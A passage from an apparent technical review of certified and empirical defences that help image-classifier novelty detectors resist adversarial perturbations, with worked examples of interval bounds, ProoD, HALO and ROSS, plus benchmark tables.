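An earlier method, CCU, adds density estimates to the classifier so that its confidence provably falls with distance from the training data. Meinke and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee for inputs close to that data, which are the ones an attacker would most likely use.

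### How interval bounds work

A certificate for nearby inputs needs a limit on the score over the whole neighbourhood. Interval bounds are the simplest way to get one. The method passes the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel through the network and computes the lowest and highest possible results at each layer. To get a neuron's highest value, it multiplies positive weights by the highest inputs and negative weights by the lowest, then adds the results. For the lowest value, it swaps the highest and lowest inputs.

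Take a detector with two inputs, one hidden neuron and a familiarity score between 0 and 1:

- *h* = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.3)
- *S* = sigmoid(1.5*h* − 0.4), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*)

A novel input has the values (0.2, 0.5). Without an attack, *h* = 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2, and the score is sigmoid(−0.1), or about 0.475. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the detector rejects the input.

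If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the first input lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the second lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The highest value inside the ReLU is 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5. The lowest is 2 × 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. So *h* lies in [0, 0.5], and the score is at most sigmoid(1.5 × 0.5 − 0.4) = sigmoid(0.35), or about 0.587. No change within this budget can raise the score to 0.7.

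By the same calculation, the certificate holds only for budgets ε below about 0.21. The upper limit on *h* is 0.2 + 3ε, and the score reaches 0.7 when *h* is about 0.83.

With one hidden neuron the limits are exact, but in larger networks they are usually too wide. Suppose the network had a second neuron identical to the first, and the next layer subtracted one from the other. The true result would always be 0, but the method would give a range from −0.5 to 0.5 because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. Such errors build up from layer to layer. If the upper limit is above the threshold, a successful attack may exist, or the limit may be too loose.

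### GOOD, a classifier trained for low guaranteed confidence

Normally trained networks tend to have very wide interval bounds, so researchers include the bounds in training. GOOD, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trains a classifier on familiar images in the usual way and on a second set of general images that stand in for novel ones. For each stand-in image, it computes an upper limit on the classifier's confidence under any perturbation within the budget, and training lowers that limit.

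The limit on confidence comes from the gaps between the raw outputs. If there are ten classes and no attack within the budget can put the leading class more than 0.5 ahead of any other, its softmax confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9*e*^−0.5), or about 15%. The lowest possible confidence for the leading class is 10%.

One example uses a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was overconfident. Outlier exposure, which trains for low confidence on unaltered novel images, gave low confidence until an attacker changed the pixels by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. ACET, which trains on attacked novel images, kept its confidence low under the attack but offered no proof. For pixel changes within the same limit, a version of GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% for every class.

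The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for street-view house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is about 2.6/255, smaller than the 4/255 and 8/255 used in many attack tests, so its certificates don't cover those attacks.

The second collection of stand-in images contained 50 million pictures from the internet, some of which still showed CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. Forcing low confidence around a picture of a dog also lowers confidence on familiar dogs. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case limit only to the easier part of each training batch, such as the easiest 80%, and treated the rest as unattacked. Raising this percentage favours guaranteed detection over the detection of unaltered novel inputs.

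Bitterwolf and colleagues said that GOOD lost almost no accuracy. But a year later, the same three researchers gave its CIFAR-10 accuracy as 91%, which they called far from the state of the art, and said that it doesn't scale to ImageNet because interval bounds are too loose in deep networks.

### ProoD, a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Their answer was ProoD, which splits the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability *d* that an input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier of any size assigns probabilities to the *K* classes. The final probability of a class is

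*d* × (the classifier's probability) + (1 − *d*)/*K*.

If the discriminator gives an input probability 1 of being novel, every class gets probability 1/*K*, and if it gives probability 0, the classifier's output is unchanged.

The classifier's probability can never exceed 1, so the final confidence can never exceed *d* × (*K* − 1)/*K* + 1/*K*, and only *d* needs a certificate. With ten classes and a proof that *d* stays below 0.2, an attacker who drives the classifier to full confidence still cannot raise the final confidence above 0.28. If the small network in the worked example served as the discriminator, its limit of 0.587 would keep the final confidence to at most 0.628, below the 0.7 threshold. With only two classes, the limit would be 0.793 and the certificate would fail, because confidence in a two-class system starts at 50%.

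The builder trains the discriminator on unaltered familiar images and on the worst case around each novel image. This requires one bound per image, whereas GOOD requires one for every pair of classes, and Meinke and colleagues found the training much more stable. They also require every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The ReLU values entering that layer are never negative, so as they grow with distance from the data, they push *d* towards 0. This reverses the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues described.

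The classifier does most of the detection on unaltered novel images, since it has also learned to give them low confidence. The discriminator matters when an attacker has corrupted the classifier's confidence. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection performance compared with a system without the certificate.

The discriminator's training gives equal weight to familiar inputs and to the worst novel ones, so *d* tends to be low even for familiar inputs. The builder can correct this by adding a constant to the discriminator's output, but this weakens the absolute guarantee. Adding 3, for instance, raises a limit of 0.2 on *d* to about 0.83. The constant cannot be learned in training, because training would raise *d* until the guarantee was gone.

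ProoD certifies only the neighbourhoods of novel inputs. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out attacks on familiar inputs because resisting them reduces accuracy. An attacker can therefore still try to get a familiar input rejected or make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The proofs also cover only the particular novel inputs for which someone computes the limits. They don't show that the discriminator recognises other kinds of novel input.

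### Refusing every altered input within the budget

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for altered familiar inputs, which ProoD does not cover. The guarantee uses the classifier's margin, which is the difference between its two highest raw outputs, and the Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes.

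Suppose "cat" leads by *q* on the original image, and "dog" leads by *q̂* after an attack. The difference between the two outputs has moved by at least *q* + *q̂*. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, it can move by at most √2 × *L* × ε, so a successful attack satisfies *q* + *q̂* ≤ √2 × *L* × ε. The original margin *q* is unknown at detection time, but it cannot be negative, so *q̂* is also at most √2 × *L* × ε. Rejecting every input with a margin up to that bound therefore catches every attack within the budget that changes the label.

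For *L* = 1 and ε = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.42. The detector accepts a clean image with a margin of 0.9 and rejects a harmless one with a margin of 0.3. If only the clean inputs that the detector accepts needed protection, half the cut-off would be enough. The margins of two accepted inputs with different labels would still add up to more than the original cut-off, so the inputs would have to be more than ε apart. This is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem.

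Zhang and colleagues tested the full guarantee on SortNet, a type of network whose design fixes *L* at 1, using CIFAR-10. The detector refused every successful attack, as the proof requires, but it also refused many clean images:

| ℓ2 budget ε | Successful attacks refused | Clean images refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 95.0% |

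A comparison detector that refused images with a certified radius below ε rejected 22.0% of clean images at ε = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues' cut-off is algebraically the same rule, although they present the comparison as showing an advantage of their approach. The improvement probably comes from how differently the two detectors calculate the radius.

For ordinary networks, no useful value of *L* is known. Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value from the input and a nearby version that the detector generates. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every successful attack in the main test, but they also rejected about 15% of clean images at ε = 0.05 and about 93% at ε = 0.5. An ℓ∞ version rejected 90.5% of clean images at a perturbation limit of only 2/255.

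Zhang and colleagues count between 62% and 83% of the attacks in the main test as certified, but in a much weaker sense of the word. Whether a refusal qualifies depends on the original image, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The percentage also covers only the attacks that the researchers ran, so others could still succeed. When they designed attacks to produce a wide margin, the certified share fell to between 3% and 31%. The detectors still refused all of these attacks, and a more cautious estimate of *L* restored most of the certified share. But the researchers didn't design the attacks to distort the estimate itself, so a stronger adaptive attack may exist.

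None of this is a guarantee about novelty. If the classifier labels a bicycle "horse" by a wide margin, the detector accepts it.

### Detectors that update themselves

The last kind of guarantee concerns detectors that keep learning after deployment. Some store inputs that look novel in a memory bank and judge later inputs partly by their similarity to the stored ones. If a detector stores a familiar input by mistake, similar familiar inputs start to look novel and it stores them too. Balachandran (2026) modelled this feedback in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* and proposed a way to remove it.

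Let ρ be the share of familiar inputs in a bank meant to hold only novel ones. Across 4.3 million admissions, Balachandran found that the share of familiar inputs among new entries was close to 0.048 + 0.947ρ. ρ stops changing when it equals that expression, at ρ = 0.048/(1 − 0.947), or about 0.91. In streams where novel inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, the banks ended up more than 90% familiar. The detectors' AUROC fell by 16.3 percentage points on average, and by 11.4 in a repeat with new random seeds.

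The proposed detector compares every input with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs collected before deployment, and does not use the bank to decide what to add to it. If a new familiar input is interchangeable with those in the reserve, it is equally likely to have any rank when they are all ordered by novelty. Refusing only inputs that rank in the most novel 10% therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 10%. An input is added to the bank only if it ranks in roughly the most novel 0.6%. With a reserve of 1,500 inputs and batches of 64, this limits wrong additions to about 0.62 per batch on average, however contaminated the bank already is.

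These limits hold even if an attacker knows the code and the reserve and can submit any novel inputs, because both limits concern only how familiar inputs rank. They do assume that the attacker cannot alter the familiar inputs or the reserve.

Balachandran tested this in 360 runs, 72 at each of five attack strengths. The attacker moved every novel input part of the way towards the nearest familiar one in feature space:

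| Distance moved | Mean false-alarm rate | Highest share of familiar inputs in the bank | Novel inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attack) | 5.8% | 0.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 0% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 0% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% |

The false-alarm guarantees held at every attack strength. One run without an attack had a false-alarm rate of 11.2%, but this is consistent with the guarantees because they concern the probability of each false alarm, and the rate in a single run can vary by chance. Detection nevertheless fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. These certificates would be useless against an intruder at a door because they do not limit false acceptance.

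The attack changed feature values directly, whereas a real attacker would have to find an image that produces those values. Balachandran lists attacks on the raw input as untested. The result is therefore better evidence of what the certificates leave out than of how often a real attack would succeed.

Balachandran links the collapse to another theorem in the paper, about changes in the familiar data over time. If unusual inputs become more common, either the familiar data have drifted or novel inputs that imitate rare familiar ones have appeared. Without labels, the two cases can look identical. A detector that keeps false alarms at 10% in the first case can detect at most 69% of the imitations in the second if they make up 5% of the stream, and at most 53% if they make up 10%. These limits are far above 0.4%, so they don't explain the collapse by themselves. A simpler explanation is that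 the strongest attacks put novel inputs almost on top of familiar ones. The detector refused these inputs even less often than real familiar ones.

Drift can also invalidate the guarantee, which assumes that the reserved data still resemble current familiar inputs. When Balachandran set the threshold on training data, the false-alarm rate in use was 19.4%, nearly twice the target.

### Which guarantees need choices made before training

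GOOD requires the most decisions before training, when the classifier's builder has to choose the budget, the stand-in novel images and an architecture shallow enough for interval bounds. Analysing a network after training is possible but less effective. Meinke and colleagues cite a study that applied leading verification methods to ACET networks, which had been trained on attacks but not for verification, and obtained significantly weaker guarantees than GOOD's.

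ProoD moves these decisions from the classifier to the discriminator. The guarantee holds even if a team trains the two separately, so the team can add this protection to an existing classifier. It still has to train the discriminator to resist attacks. Meinke and colleagues got stronger guarantees by training the classifier together with the finished discriminator.

The full Lipschitz guarantee requires a classifier designed to have limited sensitivity to input changes. The weaker version works on a finished classifier, but how that classifier was trained still affects how many clean images the detector rejects. At ε = 0.5, adversarial training of the CIFAR-10 classifier cut the share of clean images that one detector rejected from 93.6% to 32.2%.

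Balachandran's limits on false alarms and contamination need no retraining, but the team has to set aside the reserve before deployment and keep the bank out of admission decisions. Both choices concern the system around the model. Median smoothing, which bounds a finished detector's score by taking the median over noisy copies of an input, also works without retraining. So not every guarantee has to come before training. A team that wants GOOD's or ProoD's kind of proof against false acceptance must plan for a component it can certify, but it can add a limit on false alarms later.

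## Experiments on defences built in during training

The certified methods, GOOD and ProoD, train a network against calculated bounds on what any attack could do. Most built-in defences instead train it against attacks found by a search. They offer no proof of robustness, but they avoid the loose bounds that make certified training difficult in deep networks. They combine two older techniques, outlier exposure and adversarial training.

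### Outlier exposure and adversarial training

Outlier exposure adds a second set of training images, the outliers, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. Training still rewards the correct label on familiar images, but on outliers it rewards giving every class the same probability. A classifier for cats, dogs and horses might be trained on thousands of outliers showing bicycles, beaches and mailboxes. The builder hopes that the classifier will then also give low confidence to other unfamiliar images, such as a fox, so that low confidence can be used to detect novelty.

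Adversarial training makes its altered, correctly labelled images by searching within the budget for the change that most increases the network's error. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), builds the change in a fixed number of small steps. Experimenters use the same kind of search, generally with more steps, to attack the finished detector.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, combined the two techniques in a method called ALOE, which attacks both the familiar images and the outliers during training. Training adjusts the network *f* to minimise

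average of max CE(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over familiar inputs + λ × average of max CE(*f*(*x′* + δ), *U*) over outliers.

Each "max" covers all changes δ of size at most ε. Training minimises the total while the search for δ maximises it, so researchers call this a min-max objective.

CE, the cross-entropy, measures error. In the first term, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label *y*. In the second, *U* stands for equal probabilities across all classes, and CE is minus the natural logarithm of each class's probability, averaged over all classes. This average is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight λ controls how much the outliers count, and Chen and colleagues set it to 0.5.

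Suppose the network gives an unaltered image of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and the worst change within the budget lowers this to 0.4. The first term rises from 0.105 to 0.916. For a bicycle, the network gives the three classes almost equal probabilities, so CE is about 1.099, its minimum. The worst change moves the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and CE rises to 2.032. Without attacks, the total is 0.105 + 0.5 × 1.099 = 0.654, close to the minimum of 0.549. Attacks raise it to 0.916 + 0.5 × 2.032 = 1.932, leaving training much more error to reduce.

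Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with versions of it with parts removed. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier, six sets of novel images and an attacker who altered both familiar and novel inputs. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure only | 98.5% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Attacks on familiar images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 48.0% |
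| Attacks on familiar images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 59.2% |
| Attacks on both (ALOE) | 98.3% | 91.3% | 75.5% |

Each part of the combination helped, but despite an AUROC of 91.3%, ALOE still accepted 54% of altered novel images at 1/255 when its threshold accepted 95% of altered familiar ones. That share was much lower with a classifier for German traffic signs, at 0.7% for 1/255 and 16.1% for 4/255. The task was probably easier there because the novel inputs were scenes, textures and objects that look little like traffic signs.

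### Later methods under a common test

These early figures are now mainly of historical interest because researchers have since moved to larger perturbation budgets and stronger attacks. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained seven methods, including their own, on CIFAR-10 and attacked them all with 40-step PGD at 8/255. Several of these methods differ in design from ALOE.

ATOM (2021) gives the classifier an extra class for novel inputs. It concentrates on informative outliers and, during training, attacks some of them to push them closer to the boundary between acceptance and refusal. It doesn't attack familiar images. TRADES (2019) is a form of adversarial training for classifiers and uses no outliers. OSAD also uses no outliers, but adds layers that remove noise from the network's internal features.

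ATD, the method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, separates the detector from the classifier. An adversarially trained classifier turns each image into features, and a small discriminator network judges whether the features come from a familiar image. A generator network produces artificial features that resemble familiar ones, which gives the discriminator a wider range of outliers than a fixed collection would. Training uses attacked versions of the familiar images and the real outliers, but not of the generated outliers. In a two-dimensional example, attacking the generated outliers did not produce resistance to attacks, perhaps because these outliers keep changing during training.

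HALO replaces ALOE's two terms with separate terms for accuracy and stability. On a familiar image, the accuracy term rewards the correct label, and the stability term penalises any difference between the network's outputs before and after an attack. On an outlier, the accuracy term instead rewards equal probabilities for all labels. HALO also has a "helper" term, which discourages the network from resisting changes well beyond the budget, since unnecessary resistance reduces accuracy.

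The table averages the AUROC over six collections of novel images.

| Method | No attack | Familiar inputs altered | Novel inputs altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| OSAD | 79.1% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
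| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

Training against attacks clearly improves robustness. Outlier exposure has nearly the best AUROC without an attack, but its AUROC falls almost to zero under one. HALO's is about five points lower without an attack, but stays at nearly 80% when an attacker alters novel inputs. ATOM's results show that a detector can resist false acceptance without resisting false rejection. Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed the same with a small two-dimensional problem that a perfect detector could solve. Training on attacked familiar points left gaps around the outliers, training on attacked outliers left gaps around the familiar points, and only training on both closed all the gaps.

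MNIST digits raise ATD's averages considerably, as its AUROC on them was 95.5% with both kinds of input altered. Without MNIST, its average in the last column drops to 39.6%, and HALO's to 58.8%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's detector overfitted to this simple collection.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to ATD, whose developers had used a classifier trained on extra images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 500,000 extra images for both methods. HALO still led on most measures, but when only novel inputs were altered, HALO averaged 80.1% and ATD 79.8%. Against attacks of that kind, the choice between these two methods may matter less than the amount of training data.

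Raising the number of attack steps from 40 to 120 hardly changed HALO's results, and attacks that didn't use the network's internals did less damage than those that did. Both findings are evidence that HALO does not merely mislead the attack's search for damaging inputs. However, the attack was designed to change the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how evenly its probabilities are spread, whereas the detector used a related score called GEN. An attack on GEN itself, or a combination of different searches, might do more damage.

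When Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, no method had an AUROC above 50% with both familiar and novel inputs altered. With CIFAR-10 images as the novel inputs, HALO's AUROC fell to 43.1%, worse than guessing, even when only those images were altered. The results on CIFAR-10 therefore give little reason to expect the same protection in a product that has to recognise many similar classes.

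### Where the outliers come from

Builders can't collect every kind of novel input in advance, so they depend on how well their training outliers represent the rest. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise ALOE because they think it works only if those outliers closely resemble the novel inputs met in use, which they say is seldom the case.

The clean results for outlier exposure fit this criticism. Its AUROC was 99.97% on TinyImageNet but 90.6% on CIFAR-100. The training outliers came from TIN597, which shares no images with the TinyImageNet test set but appears to have a similar origin, so the network may partly have learned to recognise that kind of picture. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found another sign of the problem. When they added a helper term for outliers as well, HALO's average AUROC with both kinds of input altered fell from 60.4% to 51.1%. They suggest the narrower margins hurt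 performance because training outliers resemble later novel inputs less than familiar training images resemble later familiar ones.

*RODEO* (2025) tailors the outliers to the familiar data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say it uses models pre-trained on images and text to supplement the outliers. On CIFAR-10, its detection score without an attack was 87.4%, compared with 58.2% when the outliers came from a different prompt-based technique. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack, its score was 70.2%. RODEO and HALO were not part of the same test, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

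Without adversarial training, the tailored outliers offered no protection, and the attack reduced the score from 93.1% to 0%. The full method also did badly on MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of products with and without manufacturing defects, where its score fell from 61.5% to 14.9%. A scratch or a missing screw changes only a small part of a picture, so generated outliers may not capture well what makes such a product abnormal.

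As the defenders rightly reply, a generator can produce a much broader range of outliers than a fixed collection contains. But a builder still has to choose the generator and what it should produce, and the only way to find out whether those choices were good is to test the detector on novel inputs that played no part in them.

### Detectors that know only one class

Some detectors learn from a single class, such as normal products on a production line. They have no class probabilities to spread evenly and usually no outliers to train on. Many use an autoencoder and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. An attacker can get a familiar input rejected by raising its error, or a novel one accepted by lowering it.

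Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, found that defences developed for classifiers had limited effect on one-class novelty detectors. Adversarial training, for instance, can prepare a detector only for attacks on images of the known class, because the training set contains no novel images.

Their own defence, PrincipaLS, discards most of the information that passes between the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. It can do this because a one-class detector needs only the information that describes familiar inputs, whereas a classifier has to keep the information that separates its classes.

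PrincipaLS uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If the encoder produces 64 values at each of 16 positions in an image (1,024 in all), PrincipaLS first reduces the 64 values at each position to one, leaving 16. It then represents those 16 values with fewer numbers, say 8, and expands the result back to the original size for the decoder. The directions come from training and stay fixed afterwards, so an attacked image can't change them.

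For example, suppose each input has two values, and familiar inputs vary mainly along the direction (0.6, 0.8). PrincipaLS keeps only an input's position along that direction. An input with values (3, 4) has position 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If an attacker moves it to (3.4, 3.7), the position is still 5, so PrincipaLS removes the change. Moving it to (3.3, 4.4) instead raises the position to 5.5, and the attack still works. An attacker who knows the defence will aim for changes that alter the position, but has far fewer to choose from. Lo and colleagues add adversarial training to defend against these.

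In their illustration, the detector is trained only on the digit 8. PrincipaLS makes it turn every altered digit into something like an 8, so an altered 3 still produces a large reconstruction error. They tested the defence on seven detectors, five datasets and eight attacks, including one that altered only the border of an image. They report consistent gains under attack and, unusually, better performance on unaltered inputs. That is plausible, since a detector that can produce only 8s also reconstructs an unaltered 3 badly. The defence is less likely to work as well when the single class is varied, because the detector then has to keep more information, which an attacker can also use.

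### Training a detector to recognise attacks

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) applied adversarial training to a detector that checks whether somebody has altered an input to fool the classifier, not whether the input is novel. The detector treats an unaltered image of a fox as harmless, even if the classifier was trained only on cats, dogs and horses.

Lapid and colleagues' method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains the detector on images altered to fool both the classifier and the detector. The attacker has full access to both. A simple attack that optimises the sum of the two goals can stall because a change that helps with one may hinder the other. They therefore used stronger searches, which either work only on the goal not yet achieved or adjust each step so that progress on one goal doesn't undo the other. They report much better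 detection of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, street-view house numbers and ImageNet, using six detector designs.

They also say that their approach eliminates the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack. This is true of the classifier, which is not retrained, but not necessarily of the whole system, which gives no answer for any clean image that the detector rejects. Tramèr's theorem also applies here, so a claim of strong resistance at a large budget with few false alarms would need very thorough attack testing.

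ALOE and HALO train the network to treat an altered stop sign as familiar, because refusing it would count as a false rejection, whereas RADAR trains its detector to refuse the same sign. Chen and colleagues argue that slightly altered familiar images are still familiar. When they attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers at 1/255, ALOE's detector refused only 8.9% of the altered images, at a threshold that refused 5% of clean ones.

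ALOE's protection against joint attacks therefore has to come from the classifier labelling images correctly. At 1/255, its classifier correctly labelled 84.0% of altered images, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary classifier. At 8/255, HALO's classifier correctly labelled only 47.6%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked the classifier and the detector separately, so their results don't show how many of the mislabelled images would also get past the detector. The usual training objective is wrong for a novelty detector that has to catch misread signs.

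### Effects on ordinary novelty detection

Most of a detector's inputs will not come from attackers, so its performance when not under attack matters too. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, examined how training affects this performance. They applied 21 add-on detectors to each of 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The novel inputs came from eight collections and were not altered by attacks.

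Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers made better novelty detectors only up to the accuracy of the standard network, 76.2%. Below that level, where most of the networks had undergone adversarial training, higher accuracy went with better detection (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match). Above it, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, although researchers had often assumed that greater accuracy improves detection.

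Adversarial training reduces accuracy and narrows the gaps between the classifier's raw outputs. This hurts confidence-based detectors the most, while detectors that measure distances in feature space lose less. Part of the reason may be that confidence scores work poorly on familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 90.7% when the familiar inputs were ones the classifier labelled correctly, but only 67.7% when they were ones it got wrong. At those rates, ten extra mistakes per hundred familiar inputs would lower AUROC by about 2.3 points, which is too little to explain a large drop by itself.

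None of the 56 networks had been trained to detect novelty, so the study doesn't measure how much detection performance is lost with methods such as ALOE or HALO. Training with outliers seems to recover much of the loss. In a separate test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared training methods at about the same classification accuracy under attack. TRADES, which uses no outliers, had a clean AUROC of 71.9%. HALO had 90.2% without its helper term and 92.0% with it.

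The best score also changes. Krumpl and colleagues advise builders who use unusual training methods to prefer scores based on distances or feature statistics, and they give RMDS, a distance score, as an example. On a HALO network, however, RMDS had the worst clean AUROC of the seven scores tested (83.2%) and GEN had the best (91.1%). HALO trains the network to separate familiar from novel inputs by the entropy of its output, and GEN uses that output directly. The two findings are compatible, because Krumpl and colleagues also found that the match between score and training explained 21% of the variation in results, far more than either did alone. A team that picks a score from a general ranking and then adds adversarial training therefore needs to test the two together again.

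### What the training costs

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the budget. At 1/255, ALOE reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.1% to 93.9% and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6%. At 8/255, HALO's classifier, which used a different network, was 84.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. It therefore mislabelled about one familiar image in six, an error rate that would be hard to accept in a vehicle or a clinic.

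Defenders reply that builders can choose how much clean performance to give up for resistance to attack. In HALO, a lower weight on the stability terms gives better accuracy and clean detection but less resistance when an attacker alters both familiar and novel inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried favouring resistance to either false acceptance or false rejection, but the best settings improved the average AUROC by only about half a point over equal weights. A project can therefore recover some clean performance, but it can't make false acceptance much harder just by tolerating more false rejections. With ATD and RADAR, the classifier can keep its full accuracy because the detector is separate, although ATD then needs a second, adversarially trained classifier to supply its features.

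Stoica and colleagues object to the amount of computation that ALOE and ATOM require. A ten-step search adds about ten passes through the network for every training image, and methods that also attack outliers need the extra passes for those too. Training HALO on CIFAR-10 took an hour and a quarter on one high-end graphics processor, or 23 hours for the version with extra data. ImageNet has about 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and at the size that Krumpl and colleagues used, each has 49 times as many pixels. Adversarial training at that scale is demanding but feasible, as their study included adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The extra computation falls mainly in training, and recurs whenever the classes or the data change enough to require retraining.

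A harder problem is that training prepares the network only for the changes it has practised. HALO's helper term deliberately limits resistance beyond the trained budget, and the main comparison used only ℓ∞ distance, whose small budgets exclude stickers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that HALO still beat the other methods at nearly every ℓ∞ budget they tried, except 1/255, where ATOM resisted false acceptance slightly better. They leave new attack types to future work. Lo and colleagues' border attack goes further, because somebody could reproduce it physically by putting a printed frame around an object.

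## Experiments on defences added to a finished model

To train a network against attacks, a team needs its weights, suitable training data and a lot of computing time. Teams that buy a model or download a public one may lack all three. Gursoy and Mansard point out that builders also often reuse one trained network for several tasks. Retraining it for one task could make it worse at the others. An add-on score avoids these problems because it leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged. The team can also replace the score later without replacing the model.

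Add-ons still need some access to the model. The simplest scores use only the class probabilities, while distance scores need values from an inner layer. TriScore also needs gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in those values. If a supplier's online service returns only a label, none of these scores will work.

### A denoising filter for the box monitor

Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar left defences against their box-monitor attack to future work. Hajj Ibrahim then studied denoising auto-encoders as a defence in a master's thesis, *Security of Abstraction Based Novelty Detection in Deep Learning* (2021). The journal article that followed, *On the security of deep learning novelty detection* (2022), describes auto-encoders as "a plausible defense mechanism" and calls for more research from the defender's side.

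A denoising auto-encoder is a network trained to reproduce familiar images from copies with random noise added. It can sit in front of a finished classifier and its monitor and filter out part of an attacker's change as if it were noise.

In the earlier example, the fox's neuron value was 1.15 and the box for "cat" ended at 1.10. Shifting every pixel by about 1.6/255 lowered the value by 0.05 and got the fox accepted. If a filter removed four-fifths of that shift, the value would fall only to 1.14 and the monitor would still reject the picture. But an attacker who knew about the filter could make the shift five times as large, about 8/255, and succeed if the filter still removed four-fifths of it. The filter would force the attacker to make a larger change, but it wouldn't prevent the attack.

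A filter also carries a risk specific to novelty detection. Because it has learned only what familiar images look like, it may make an unfamiliar animal, such as a fox, look more like a familiar one, such as a cat. That could protect familiar inputs from false rejection but make false acceptance easier. The system could measure how much the filter changed each image and refuse those that changed a lot, but an attacker would then try to keep that change small too. An evaluation of the filter therefore needs separate results for attacks that aim to cause false rejection and those that aim to cause false acceptance, both with an attacker who knows about the filter.

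### How ROSS computes a score

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues propose, doesn't try to clean the image. It adds more noise and observes how an existing familiarity score responds. For each input, it takes four steps:

1. It makes 25 copies and adds different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. It computes the existing score for every copy and takes the median, *M*.
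3. It measures how far each copy's score is from *M* and takes the median of those distances, *D*.
4. It compares *M* with *S*₉₅, the level that the medians of 95% of familiar validation images exceed. If *M* is no higher than *S*₉₅, the final score is *M*. If it is higher, the final score is *S*₉₅ + (*M* − *S*₉₅) × (1 + 0.05/*D*).

Suppose ROSS makes only five copies, with scores of 0.62, 0.70, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.90. The median is 0.71. The distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.19, so *D* is 0.02. If *S*₉₅ is 0.60, the final score is 0.60 + 0.11 × 3.5, or about 0.99. Another input with the same median but a *D* of 0.10 would get only 0.60 + 0.11 × 1.5, or about 0.77.

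The median limits the influence of a few extreme scores. The bonus for stability rests on the assumption that noise disturbs the scores of novel inputs more than those of familiar ones. With GEN, an entropy-based score, this was true on CIFAR-10, where stability alone had an AUROC of 70.5%. But the AUROC was only 34.4% with a CIFAR-100 classifier and 38.4% with an ImageNet classifier, so novel inputs tended to be more stable than familiar ones in those cases. ROSS did about as well as the median alone with both of these classifiers, which suggests that the bonus had little effect.

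ROSS gives the bonus only to inputs whose median is already above *S*₉₅, so at that threshold it accepts exactly the same inputs as the median alone. Yet Stoica and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 45.8% for ROSS and 53.8% for the median on CIFAR-10 without an attack. A gap this large implies that the test used a threshold above *S*₉₅, perhaps because they recalculated it on the test images. In a product that used *S*₉₅ as its threshold, the bonus would change no decisions, and an attacker would only have to raise the median.

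### Results under attack

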